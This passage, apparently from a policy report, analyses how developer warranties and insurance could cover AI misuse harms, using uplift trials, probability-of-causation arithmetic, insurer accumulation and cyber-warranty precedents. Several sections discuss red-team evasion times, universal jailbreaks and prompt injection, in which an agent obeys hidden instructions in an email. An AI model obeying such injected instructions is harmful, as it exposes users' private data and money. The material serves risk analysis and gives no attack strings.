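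The result also depends on several other assumptions. The requests have to represent what real attackers would ask. The red teamers have to be more capable on average than the novices they stand in for. They also have to be trying, so the example developer pays them bonuses for success and bars them from owning its shares. Attackers have to make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded model, and the model has to affect risk only by changing how long their work takes. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose each one so that any error overstates the risk. This seems hardest to do for the assumption that attempts are independent, because one published jailbreak helps every attacker at once.

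The laboratory trial gives some idea of how far to trust the expert estimates used in the calculation. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to predict the trial's results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters were predicting an experiment with published rules, whereas the persistence of would-be terrorists is much harder to study.

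### The chance that the model caused a particular harm

After an attack, an arbitrator would need to know whether it would have happened without the model, which even a perfect uplift trial could not establish.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt some harm and 100 of them would succeed without AI. If a model makes success 1.42 times as likely, 142 succeed. (That ratio comes from harmless laboratory tasks, so it only illustrates the arithmetic.) If the model never hinders anyone, it made the difference in 42 of the 142 cases. The chance that it made the difference in any one of them, with no other evidence, is 42/142, or about 30%. More generally, if RR is the ratio of the two success rates,

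probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which here requires a ratio above 2. At 1.42, the developer would owe nothing for any of the 142 cases, although its model caused 42 of them. If the ratio were 2.1, the developer would owe compensation for all 210 cases, including the 100 that would have happened anyway.

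A contract could avoid this cliff by paying in proportion to the probability. A victim who lost $10 million would receive about $3 million, and over 142 such cases the developer would pay the equivalent of 42 full losses. That would give the developer roughly the right incentive if somebody knew the ratio. With the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62, the payment for a $10 million loss could range from nothing to $6.2 million.

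The formula also assumes that the model never hinders anyone, but the bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found could easily hinder people. If it ruined 30 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the model must have made the difference in 72 of the 142 harms, and the probability of causation would rise to 51%. The trial results would look the same, but the victim would win in court. The 30% is therefore only a minimum. This problem affects proportional payment less, because the model still adds 42 harms overall.

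Evidence about the particular offender can greatly change the probability. If chat logs show that someone had failed for months and succeeded the day after a model corrected one of their mistakes, an arbitrator could reasonably conclude that the model mattered. Most cases will probably be less clear.

### Three possible triggers

A contract could connect payment to uplift before release, during use or after a harm.

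| Trigger | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured uplift exceeds a threshold before release | A trial comparing people with and without the model | The developer and whoever runs the trial |
| Estimated risk exceeds a limit after release | Red-team times, ban records, reported jailbreaks and expert estimates | Mostly the developer |
| A victim proves harm | The loss, the offender's use of the model, and grounds for thinking it made a difference | The victim, the police and the developer |

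Amazon has already used something like the first trigger internally. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 527 people with limited scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only public tools such as a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. The main test of uplift required a statistically significant rise of at least a tenth of the scale in at least one score, both for people planning from scratch and for people improving an existing plan. Only the radiological plans showed uplift by this test. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filter, and in a second round of testing the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

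An arbitrator could apply such a rule fairly easily, and it would take effect while the developer could still change the model. But no customer would have lost anything by then, so the rule would make more sense as a condition for release, or as a way to set the size of a bond, than as a warranty. Expert scores are also only a proxy for real success, since nobody carried out the plans. A jailbreak published soon after release could make the result irrelevant, unless trial participants had already used one that worked as well.

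Requiring statistical significance would also reward weak trials, because a developer that recruited very few people would seldom find significant uplift, however dangerous its model was. The contract could instead require the developer to show that uplift was probably below a limit. The laboratory trial's pooled result, with its upper bound of 2.62, would pass a limit of three but fail a limit of two. A developer that wanted to pass the stricter limit would have a reason to run a larger trial.

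The tests that developers already run before release would not be enough. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several from OpenAI's latest report. In one, the model predicted which hypotheses a set of 21 unpublished experimental results would support. In another, it did as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it could on its own. Such tests measure the model's abilities, but they do not compare people who have the model with people who don't.

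A trigger based on estimated risk would respond to jailbreaks found after release. The parties would have to fix the experts' guesses in the contract to avoid arguing about them at every claim. After that, the estimate could change only when the measured evasion time did. In the example above, a limit of $10 million of uplift a year amounts to a promise that evasion will take at least 74 days, so the parties might as well write 74 days into the contract and use the risk model only to choose that number. They would also want an outside red team, since a developer that had to pay when its own estimate rose would have a reason to search less hard for jailbreaks.

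Paying only after proven harm would avoid payments for dangers that never materialised, but the evidence would be scattered. The developer has the chat logs, the police may have the offender's computer, and the victim may have no evidence beyond the loss itself. A contract could require the developer to keep its logs for several years and show them to an arbitrator. It could also set in advance the share of the loss to be paid, perhaps 30% if the logs contain a prohibited answer about the method the offender used, and 60% if they also show that the offender had been failing without it. These percentages would be crude, but the parties would have agreed on them before either knew who would benefit. The worst harms would also be rare, so an insurer would have very few past losses to use in pricing the warranty.

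## What insurers cover, exclude and can price

A developer that promised to pay for safeguard failures could buy insurance against those payments. Better safeguards would lower the premium only if the insurer could estimate how likely and how large the payments would be, and was willing to cover them.

### How an insurer sets a premium

Suppose a policy pays $1 million if a company's AI agent causes a covered loss, and the chance of that in any year is 1%. The expected loss is $10,000. The insurer also has to cover its running costs and profit, which might take 30% of the premium, and it adds a charge for uncertainty. That charge pays investors for keeping money in reserve in case a year turns out much worse than average:

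premium = (expected loss + cost of the reserve) / (1 − share for costs and profit)

An insurer with 1,000 of these policies expects 10 losses a year. If the losses are independent, there will usually be between 7 and 13, and the chance of more than 21 is below 1 in 1,000. To survive all but the worst year in 1,000, the insurer therefore needs $11 million beyond the $10 million it expects to pay. If investors want 8% a year for risking that money, the reserve costs $880 per policy, and the premium comes to about $15,500.

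Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and that losses can come only from a flaw in that model, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year. The expected number of losses is still 10, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It has to keep $990 million in reserve, which costs $79,200 per policy.

| | Independent losses | One shared model | Three models, used equally |
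|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Losses the insurer must be able to pay | 21 | 1,000 | 333 |
| Premium for $1 million of cover | $15,500 | $127,000 | $51,000 |

Few companies would pay $127,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. Insurers call this problem accumulation, and the real market resembles the last column. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Many companies keep a second developer's model as a backup, which helps with outages but would not help against a jailbreak that worked on every developer's models. The paper lists universal jailbreaks among the weaknesses that could affect all AI agents at once. So far, such attacks have appeared only in research demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

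A developer's own warranty would look more like the middle column, because a universal jailbreak would break the promise to every customer at once. An insurer could not spread this risk by covering other developers too, since there are only a handful. It could limit its losses by insuring a single payment shared by all customers, such as $50 million, instead of a separate payment to each.

### Where the numbers come from

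The 1% in the example is hard to estimate. Insurers normally take such figures from past claims, but the record for AI is short and unrepresentative. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear. Past claims also go out of date quickly, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months.

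Trout and colleagues suggest using tests instead. Their formula multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability per use and by the amount of use, and adjusts the result for the system's design and safeguards, the customer's industry and the risk of accumulation. Insurers can estimate the cost from similar losses that did not involve AI, such as data breaches, and the probability from trials that imitate the customer's real work. If the factor for safeguards were 0.8 for good ones and 1.2 for poor ones, a customer with an expected loss of $50,000 could save $20,000 a year by replacing poor safeguards with good ones, before the other adjustments.

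They also propose using red teams to find the upper limit of a loss. This seems too optimistic. A red team can show that a loss of a certain size is possible, but it cannot rule out a larger one, just as passing a test is little evidence of safety against attacks nobody tried.

Severity is probably harder to estimate than frequency. Trout and colleagues estimate that between 2023 and 2025 incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% overall. They warn that the data are noisy. The sums at stake have grown. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* lists AI-related losses and claims from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An average over that range would be of little use for pricing any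 particular policy.

Detailed logs of what an AI agent did may eventually help insurers price its risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, 2026) describes a method for doing this. On 1,000 records of software tasks, controls based on those records reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. However, records of ordinary coding mistakes are little help in estimating how often a determined criminal would succeed.

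### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to map what insurers currently cover. It lists 55 threats, mostly from catalogues that security specialists use, and 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products expressly cover some AI losses, six are older types of policy such as cyber insurance, and six are exclusions that remove AI losses from a policy.

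For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the product covered the threat, excluded it or left it unclear, or whether there was no public position on it. They settled disagreements by discussion and, when still in doubt, chose the more cautious answer. They found explicit cover in 243 combinations, unclear cover in 127 and exclusions in 91. There was no public position on the other 969, often because the product had nothing to do with the threat.

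The study also applies six tests of whether a risk is insurable, which its authors condensed from a standard list published in 1982. This is how three of the threats did:

| Test | AI invents facts | Staff use AI without permission | Many companies rely on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Pass | Partly | Pass |
| Insurers can estimate probability and cost | Pass | Partly | Partly |
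| Losses are independent | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The largest loss has a limit | Pass | Partly | Fail |
| The premium suits both sides | Pass | Partly | Fail |
| The policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The last column confirms the premium arithmetic above. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses of many policyholders when one model fails. They consider this the only truly new insurance problem AI has created.

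Insurers have long refused to cover people for harm they cause intentionally, and the study found no express cover for companies that lie to investors about their AI. The same principle could affect a developer that warrants its safeguards. If its engineers knew of a universal jailbreak before it bought the policy, or knowingly exaggerated their test results, the insurer would have good grounds to refuse payment.

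It is unclear which type of insurance policy covers prompt injection. A cyber policy may pay only for unauthorised access to a computer, and it is debatable whether that includes an email with hidden instructions that an AI agent obeys. Some newer AI policies treat such an attack as a failure of the agent. Leung and colleagues expect most of these claims to stay with cyber insurers for now, and AI policies to cover what cyber policies miss.

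Leung and colleagues also warn that prompt injection is especially dangerous when an agent can read private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. Filters catch about 95% of known attacks, so an attacker who keeps trying will probably get through. No product in the study expressly covers or excludes this setup. Leung and colleagues recommend that companies remove one of the three abilities before they look for insurance, and that insurers check whether companies have done so. An insurer that made the removal a condition of cover would change how its customers build their systems, but not how the developer builds the model.

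The study classes deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate someone's face or voice, as a misuse threat. Coalition, a cyber insurer, sells cover for the cost of responding to it. But the policyholder is the targeted company, and the developer whose model produced the fake owes nothing under the policy. Cover for victims could spread widely without affecting any developer's safeguards.

Leung and colleagues relied on public materials, mainly advertising, rather than signed policies. They counted a threat as covered if a product page mentioned it by name, so they describe their figures for express cover as an upper limit. They also had no data on claims. In a companion paper, they matched the same threats to 3,054 reported incidents and found little relation between the threats that products covered and those that were causing incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss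 of accuracy as the world changes, which had caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat.

### What four sellers offer

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), has sold aiSure since 2018. A company that sells an AI system guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re covers the cost if the system falls short. This is the closest existing product to an insured warranty on safeguards, because a measured shortfall triggers payment without anyone having to prove negligence. The other three sellers of AI insurance are young firms that arrange liability policies, and Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, backs at least two of them.

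| Seller | What triggers payment | Limit | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | The AI performs worse than the seller guaranteed | Set for each guarantee | Munich Re evaluated at least one insured product, a mortgage-screening tool, itself |
| Armilla | A liability claim over a model's error or an agent's failure | $25 million since January 2026 | Armilla uses security threat catalogues in pricing its separate product warranty |
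| AIUC | A loss from an agent that invents facts, leaks data or infringes copyright, among other failures | $50 million | An audit against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Testudo | A liability claim over AI, mainly at mid-sized companies | No figure in the study by Leung and colleagues | None listed in that study |

AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links cover to testing most closely. Fortune (2025) reported that its founders include the first person Anthropic hired to work on products and sales, and a former chief operating officer of METR. To be certified under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, a company must reach set scores in tests that outside evaluators repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, whereas ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, sets no scores and will probably change about every five years.

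These tests apply to companies that build agents on someone else's model or use such agents. AIUC-1 deliberately contains no requirements for the developers of the underlying models, because thousands of companies build or use agents and an insurer can spread risk among them.

Insurers also control accumulation by excluding losses that originate in the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now. It would probably exclude the same failure that a developer's warranty would cover. If a universal jailbreak in a developer's model let a thief empty a retailer's accounts through its customer service agent, the retailer's insurer could refuse to pay, arguing that the developer's safeguards had failed.

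To prove this, the insurer would need to separate the model's faults from the retailer's. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the model without the retailer's software around it, and checking whether the retailer's instructions pressured the model to misbehave. An arbitrator could decide a warranty claim against a developer the same way. The procedure requires detailed logs, and few claims would be large enough to justify the expense.

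### Exclusions and caps

Most businesses have never bought a policy written for AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in ordinary policies as of March 2026. These policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and insurers set the premiums without considering it. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, in Insurance Business, quotes the view that existing malpractice, technology and cyber policies are a good foundation that insurers can extend to cover AI.

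Many insurers are moving to exclude AI risks. Since January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. According to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes it for injury and damage caused by a company's products. Excluding injury and damage matters for misuse because victims of a chemical attack or a sabotaged factory would bring those claims.

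The insurer W. R. Berkley has an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation could be enough to end cover. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. AIG has permission to use its exclusion but says it has no current plans to do so. Jergler reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until companies renewed their policies.

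Other insurers cover AI losses under their cyber and professional liability policies but cap what they will pay. A company with a $10 million cyber policy and a $250,000 cap on AI losses would have only 2.5% of the protection it might think it had. CSIS also describes a table, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy. Cover was available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. Leung and colleagues reported far more cover, largely because they included 14 products designed to cover AI and counted advertising as evidence.

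If these exclusions spread, businesses will bear more of the losses themselves, so they will have more reason to ask developers for warranties. Developers will also find it harder to insure the warranties they give.

### Cover for the developers themselves

The largest developers already want more insurance than they can buy. CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, equal to a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) says Anthropic is reportedly paying part of that settlement from its own funds, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, who arranges insurance for such risks, says insurers could absorb one very large loss but could not afford a developer's mistake that causes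 "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive may reduce the parent's taxes and can buy some cover from reinsurers, but the parent still bears any loss that isn't reinsured.

This shortage does not necessarily make safeguards worse. A developer that pays for its own failures has no moral hazard, and will take as much care as its assets give it reason to. But it has no outsider with money at stake who inspects its safeguards and can refuse to cover them. The shortage also limits how much a developer can credibly promise. If a developer with $1 billion in assets gave a $5 billion warranty and could insure only $300 million of it, customers could collect at most $1.3 billion.

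### The $100 billion scenario

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC published in July 2026, estimates how much an AI disaster could cost without better insurance. In its worst case, the disaster does about $100 billion of direct damage and then reduces American economic output by several trillion dollars over five years. Most of the loss comes from the reaction, as insurers withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, regulators clamp down and investors leave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so quickly that construction projects stopped until the government stepped in.

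Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the $100 billion figure is a scenario, not a forecast. To set a premium from it, an insurer would also need to know how likely the disaster was. At a chance of 1 in 100 a year, the expected direct damage would be $1 billion a year, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be $10 million.

AIUC also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells insurance for AI agents and certifies them under a standard that the report compares with rival standards. The report discloses this conflict, and its many other contributors include insurers, academics and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily agree with all of it. Some of its conclusions go against AIUC's interest. It says insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse. It also predicts that private insurers will offer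 almost no cover for disasters above $50 billion, such as bioterrorism, and proposes that governments bear most of that cost, with help from catastrophe bonds and a mutual insurer jointly owned by developers.

### What cyber insurance did for security

Twenty years ago, many people hoped that insurers would make computers safer. They expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked, then offer discounts to companies that took them. For this reason, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts in 2012 on how to expand the cyber insurance market.

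Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the cyber insurance market grew without bringing the expected improvement in security. Companies did not report most incidents, and attackers changed their methods, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could establish that a company used encryption but not whether it used it properly. Because proper checks were expensive and insurers were competing for customers, most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A surge of ransomware claims around 2020 then took them by surprise.

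Insurers are expected to base AI premiums on a developer's revenue, because AI safeguards are hard to assess. Such premiums would give the developer no reason to build a better classifier.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that even crude premiums are useful. (Trout is lead author of the AIUC report and works for AIUC, but did the research for this article before joining.) A premium that rises with use makes a risky activity more expensive, so companies do less of it, and the industry gains a reason to show that its products are safe. This may slow the race between developers. But in Tsoy's model, a cost that a company cannot reduce by investing in safety makes it sell less and invest less in safety. A crude premium is such a cost for any single developer, unless the whole industry can cooperate to lower it.

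Trout also argues that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of sending an annual questionnaire, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make this precaution standard. By contrast, Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* predicts that no customer will ever receive a payout from AI insurance.

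Trout and colleagues compared the share of premiums that the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups paid out on claims. The best quarter of these groups consistently did better than the market, and the gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. They conclude that the best insurers were choosing customers carefully and helping them to reduce losses. But these figures can't separate the two effects, because an insurer that turned away every careless applicant would pay fewer claims without making anyone more secure.

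They also cite a survey of German businesses in which losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This comparison is closer to a test of whether insurance improves security, but companies that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because insurance can encourage crime. A thief may demand a larger ransom from a company that has insurance to pay it.

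Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Suppose OpenAI paid 3% a year, or $9 million, for its $300 million of cover and could earn the same discount. It would save $2.25 million a year, so the discount alone would justify spending no more than that each year on safeguards. Like the surcharge on catastrophe bonds, this is small compared with what developers already spend on safety. An insurer would probably have more influence if it refused to cover a developer that failed a test, but only if the developer needed the cover to sell its product.

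Cyber insurers have also sometimes made it harder to learn from failures. After an attack, some have provided lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the victim, so that nobody could use them to prove negligence. Trout acknowledges this and would like the law to assign liability for some catastrophes regardless of fault. A warranty that pays whenever a specified test fails would also remove the motive for secrecy, but would give the insurer a reason to dispute the test.

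Nuclear power gives more support to the optimists. In the 1970s, with very little data, insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. According to Trout, this was roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated 1 in 20,000. Insurers also inspected the plants. The comparison fits AI accidents better than misuse, because reactors do not face attackers who study their defences and share what they find. CyberCube, which models catastrophes for insurers, notes that AI can cause losses through flawed output even when nobody is attacking it. Insurers may learn to price those losses much sooner than misuse.

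### Which failures insurers could price now

Insurers can already price a promise that an AI system will meet a measured standard on a narrow task. Munich Re has done so for years, and the same method could cover some promises about safeguards. A developer might guarantee that its classifier will refuse no more than 1% of a fixed set of harmless requests, or block at least 98% of a set of known attacks. An insurer could run the test itself before setting the premium, and the contract would fix the payout. Such a policy would reward developers for blocking known attacks and refusing fewer harmless requests, but it would not cover new attacks.

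Insurers also cover up to $50 million in losses from some mistakes and data leaks by the AI agents that businesses use. They can refuse companies with poor controls, and they can spread the risk over many customers as long as they exclude failures of the underlying model. This pressures the companies that use AI, but it affects developers only if those companies start choosing models that lower their premiums.

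A universal jailbreak is harder to price, but a contract might make this possible. Suppose that each year a neutral body picks ten skilled teams and gives each of them 40 hours to attack the model. If any team succeeds, the developer owes a single payment of $50 million. The insurer then knows the size of the loss and only has to estimate the chance that a team will succeed, rather than predict what criminals will do.

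If 60 similar teams have already failed to break the safeguards, each new team's chance of success could still be as high as 5%. The chance that at least one of ten teams succeeds would then be 40%, and the expected payment would be $20 million. If 600 teams have failed, the highest plausible chance per team falls to 0.5%, and the expected payment to about $2.4 million. At $100 an hour for each team, the extra testing would cost about $2.2 million, so a developer confident in its safeguards could save a good deal by paying for it. But it would be difficult to find 600 skilled teams and keep the results current. Automated attackers might replace some of the teams, but at least some of the testing would have to be repeated after a new model or a major change to the classifiers.

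None of the four sellers' products works this way. An insurer that tried this would probably start with a much smaller payment, and $5 million or less might be too little to change what the developer does.

Insurers still cannot use ordinary methods to price the losses that criminals cause to third parties by misusing a model. An insurer would have to estimate how many people will try, how quickly they will adapt, how much the model will help them and whether anyone will discover that they used it. For an attack with a biological weapon, the insurer would also face a loss larger than its assets. A developer could still insure a fixed first layer of such a loss, perhaps $300 million, but the insurer would set the premium mostly by judgement. If the insurer could not check the safeguards, it would have little reason to charge a careful developer less.

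## What existing technology warranties and indemnities promise

Companies that sell security software, like AI developers, face attackers who study their products and change methods, and customers who can't easily tell which products work. Even so, some of these companies have promised since 2014 to pay customers when an attack gets through. AI developers make promises too, but mostly about copyright. Both sets of contracts show which failures a technology company will pay for and how it limits what it pays.

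### Warranties on security products

WhiteHat, a company that audited its customers' security, announced the first well-known cyber warranty in 2014. If attackers broke into a customer's systems, WhiteHat would refund its fees and pay the first $250,000 of the resulting costs. It doubled that limit the following year. In Dark Reading's *Cyber Warranties*, WhiteHat's founder, Jeremiah Grossman, complains that competitors could falsely make the same claims he did about his product. A promise to pay is harder to fake, which is the idea behind Woods and Simpson's model.

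Woods and Moore's *Cyber warranties* examined the terms of 15 warranties on security products. Ten covered only defects in the product. If a faulty firewall let in a thief, the seller would repair or replace the firewall, and the buyer would bear the cost of the theft.

The other five covered some of the costs of an attack, up to limits between $10,000 and $5 million. Four of them paid for expenses such as investigators and letters to affected customers, and the fifth paid only ransoms. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or claims by outsiders, so a similar warranty on an AI model would not compensate most victims of misuse.

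Some of the exclusions were reasonable. A company that reviewed source code would not pay for attacks that used previously unknown vulnerabilities, and a back-up company would not pay for breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. Others made less sense. For example, a company that monitored networks would pay only for attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled groups that stay hidden for long periods. Woods and Moore find this strange because cruder attacks should be easier to detect.

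Most of the contracts also required customers to look after the product, often in vague terms such as "proper maintenance". Sellers with more exact requirements tended to offer more money. One seller would pay only if the customer gave up the ability to change the product's settings.

### A ransomware warranty in detail

SentinelOne sells software that protects individual computers. Since 2016 it has offered a warranty against ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. The warranty, last revised in May 2026, covers only computers that run Windows. SentinelOne pays after a successful attack "as shown in SentinelOne's logs and other records", so it holds much of the evidence for claims against it.

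SentinelOne pays the customer's actual damages, up to $1,000 for each affected computer and $1 million in any twelve months. If ransomware locked 300 of a customer's computers and did $3 million of damage, SentinelOne would owe at most $300,000. A customer could collect the full $1 million only if at least 1,000 computers were affected.

The customer must also have met 17 conditions on its settings and operating systems when the attack happened. For example, it must have turned on almost every detection engine, installed all security updates, and set aside at least 10% of each disk for copies that Windows makes automatically. No covered computer may have a pending action, such as a restart. Read literally, the customer could lose its cover because one laptop was waiting to restart. If each of 2,000 laptops had a 1 in 1,000 chance of waiting for a restart at any given moment, the chance that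 none was waiting would be only about 14%.

After an attack, the customer has one hour to add the ransomware to a blacklist and 24 hours to notify SentinelOne. If the software detected the ransomware but did not block it, the customer must also start reversing the damage within an hour. Customers that subscribe to SentinelOne's response service are exempt from these deadlines.

The definition of ransomware could cause the worst disputes. It excludes malware that a third party introduces "through a breach in the system's security", which fairly describes what a criminal does after breaking into a network. SentinelOne almost certainly doesn't mean to exclude those attacks, because customers buy the product to stop them. Still, a customer with a large claim would not want to depend on an arbitrary reading of that sentence.

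An earlier SentinelOne warranty required six settings and covered only the ransom. The company now covers more kinds of loss but imposes almost three times as many conditions, and the dollar limits are the same.

Two competitors offer similar contracts, as Sophos' *MDR Complete Warranty* and CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete Warranty* show:

| | SentinelOne | Sophos | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
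| What the seller pays for | Actual damages from ransomware | Listed costs, if ransomware destroys data for good | Expenses related to ransomware |
| Limit per computer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Total limit | $1 million a year | $1 million a year, with at most $100,000 for a ransom | $1 million or $2 million, depending on the products bought |
| One of the conditions | No computer is waiting to restart | The customer installs critical security updates within seven days | Internet-facing services use multi-factor authentication |

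Sophos requires customers to back up their data according to best practice, but pays nothing if they can restore most of it. Customers with poor back-ups have broken the contract, so the warranty is useful mainly to those whose back-ups were good but failed anyway, which will rarely happen.

Sophos also refuses claims that result from a systemic software failure affecting customers on a large scale. Like an insurer, it avoids correlated losses. An AI developer that copied this exclusion could refuse to pay for a universal jailbreak.

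Sophos can cancel its warranty at any time with reasonable notice. The warranty is also void wherever the law would treat it as insurance, and CrowdStrike's warranty has a similar rule. An AI developer's promise to pay for losses from crimes committed with its model could also be treated as insurance, which generally requires a licence to sell.

### What became of the offers

*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) counted 14 companies that had announced cyber warranties since 2014. By the end of 2023 the number had reached 21, according to *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff), and the highest advertised limit was $10 million. Few customers could collect the advertised sums. Rubrik, a backup company, announced a $5 million warranty in 2021, but only customers that stored five petabytes of data with it could get the full amount. Customers with a tenth of that or less were offered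 $250,000.

Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties* reports that four of the six warranties from before 2020 had apparently disappeared by September 2024. A larger company had bought WhiteHat and no longer advertised its warranty, and one of the other three sellers had shut down. SentinelOne and CrowdStrike, which sold the remaining two, still offer warranties. Newer warranties continue to appear or change. Rapid7, another security company, updated its own in January 2026.

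A short-lived warranty is worth little against a rare event. In 2023, 6.6% of large businesses made a claim on their cyber insurance. At that rate, about 71% would go five years without a claim, so a customer could easily pay for a warranty for as long as it lasts and never need it.

Nobody outside the companies that sell warranties knows how much they have paid out. Insurers have to report their claims to regulators, but sellers of warranties do not. Coalition reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the company had not paid a single claim in the four years it had offered a warranty. Woods and Wolff think it implausible, given CrowdStrike's size, that none of its customers had suffered an incident. The 2024 history describes a salesperson at a security conference who, when asked about warranties, proudly said much the same about another product.

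Suppose CrowdStrike's warranty had covered an average of 1,000 customers over those four years. By the 3/n rule, a record of no payments would mean that at most about 0.075% of them qualified for one each year. Large businesses claim on their insurance at almost 90 times that rate. Good protection could explain some of the gap, but the warranty's narrow terms probably explain much of it. For example, many insurance claims are for email fraud and fraudulent money transfers, which the warranty probably did not cover.

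Coalition sells cyber insurance and argues that customers should buy it instead of warranties, so it has a reason to emphasise their failures. Woods works at both Coalition and the University of Edinburgh, but his 2023 paper is fairly favourable to warranties. It suggests that governments could encourage them, for example by considering them when buying software.

### Market fix, marketing device or check on exaggeration

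Woods and Moore ask whether cyber warranties fix the market, merely help with marketing, or stop sellers from exaggerating. If warranties fixed the market, customers could use them to identify good products, and sellers would have a reason to improve their products.

The best evidence for this comes from customer ratings. Woods collected about 13,600 ratings of 31 products that protect individual computers. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the others averaged 4.46. The difference is highly statistically significant if every rating is independent evidence, but ratings of the same product reflect the same strengths and weaknesses, so the comparison is really between five products and 26. Woods acknowledges that ratings reflect things like customer service, and that customers struggle to judge how well a product stops attacks even after buying it.

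Even if products with warranties are better, the warranties may not have improved them. Signalling theory predicts the same pattern even if no company changed its products.

The payments may also be too small to affect engineering. Dark Reading reports that SentinelOne tested its software and found that about 1% of protected devices would be infected with ransomware in a year. At $1,000 per infected device, the warranty would cost the company at most $10 per protected device each year, and halving the infection rate would save $5. With ten million devices under warranty, the saving would be $50 million a year, which could pay for a lot of engineering. But if the warranty's conditions let customers collect on only one infection in 50, the saving would be $1 million, so the conditions matter at least as much as the amount promised per device.

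The marketing explanation fits more of the record. Companies announced large limits, attached conditions that many customers would struggle to meet, and often withdrew the offer within a few years. Woods told Coalition that a seller has little reason to continue a warranty after "a quick splash in the press". He told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that he did not think warranties transfer risk away from the client.

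Woods and Moore conclude that warranties do not transfer enough risk to fix the market, but do discourage companies from exaggerating. A company can advertise that its code reviews keep attackers out, but if it also has to write a warranty, it will admit that it cannot find every unknown vulnerability. Woods and Moore base this on the wording of the contracts and did not check whether advertising became more accurate. Customers benefit only if they read the fine print.

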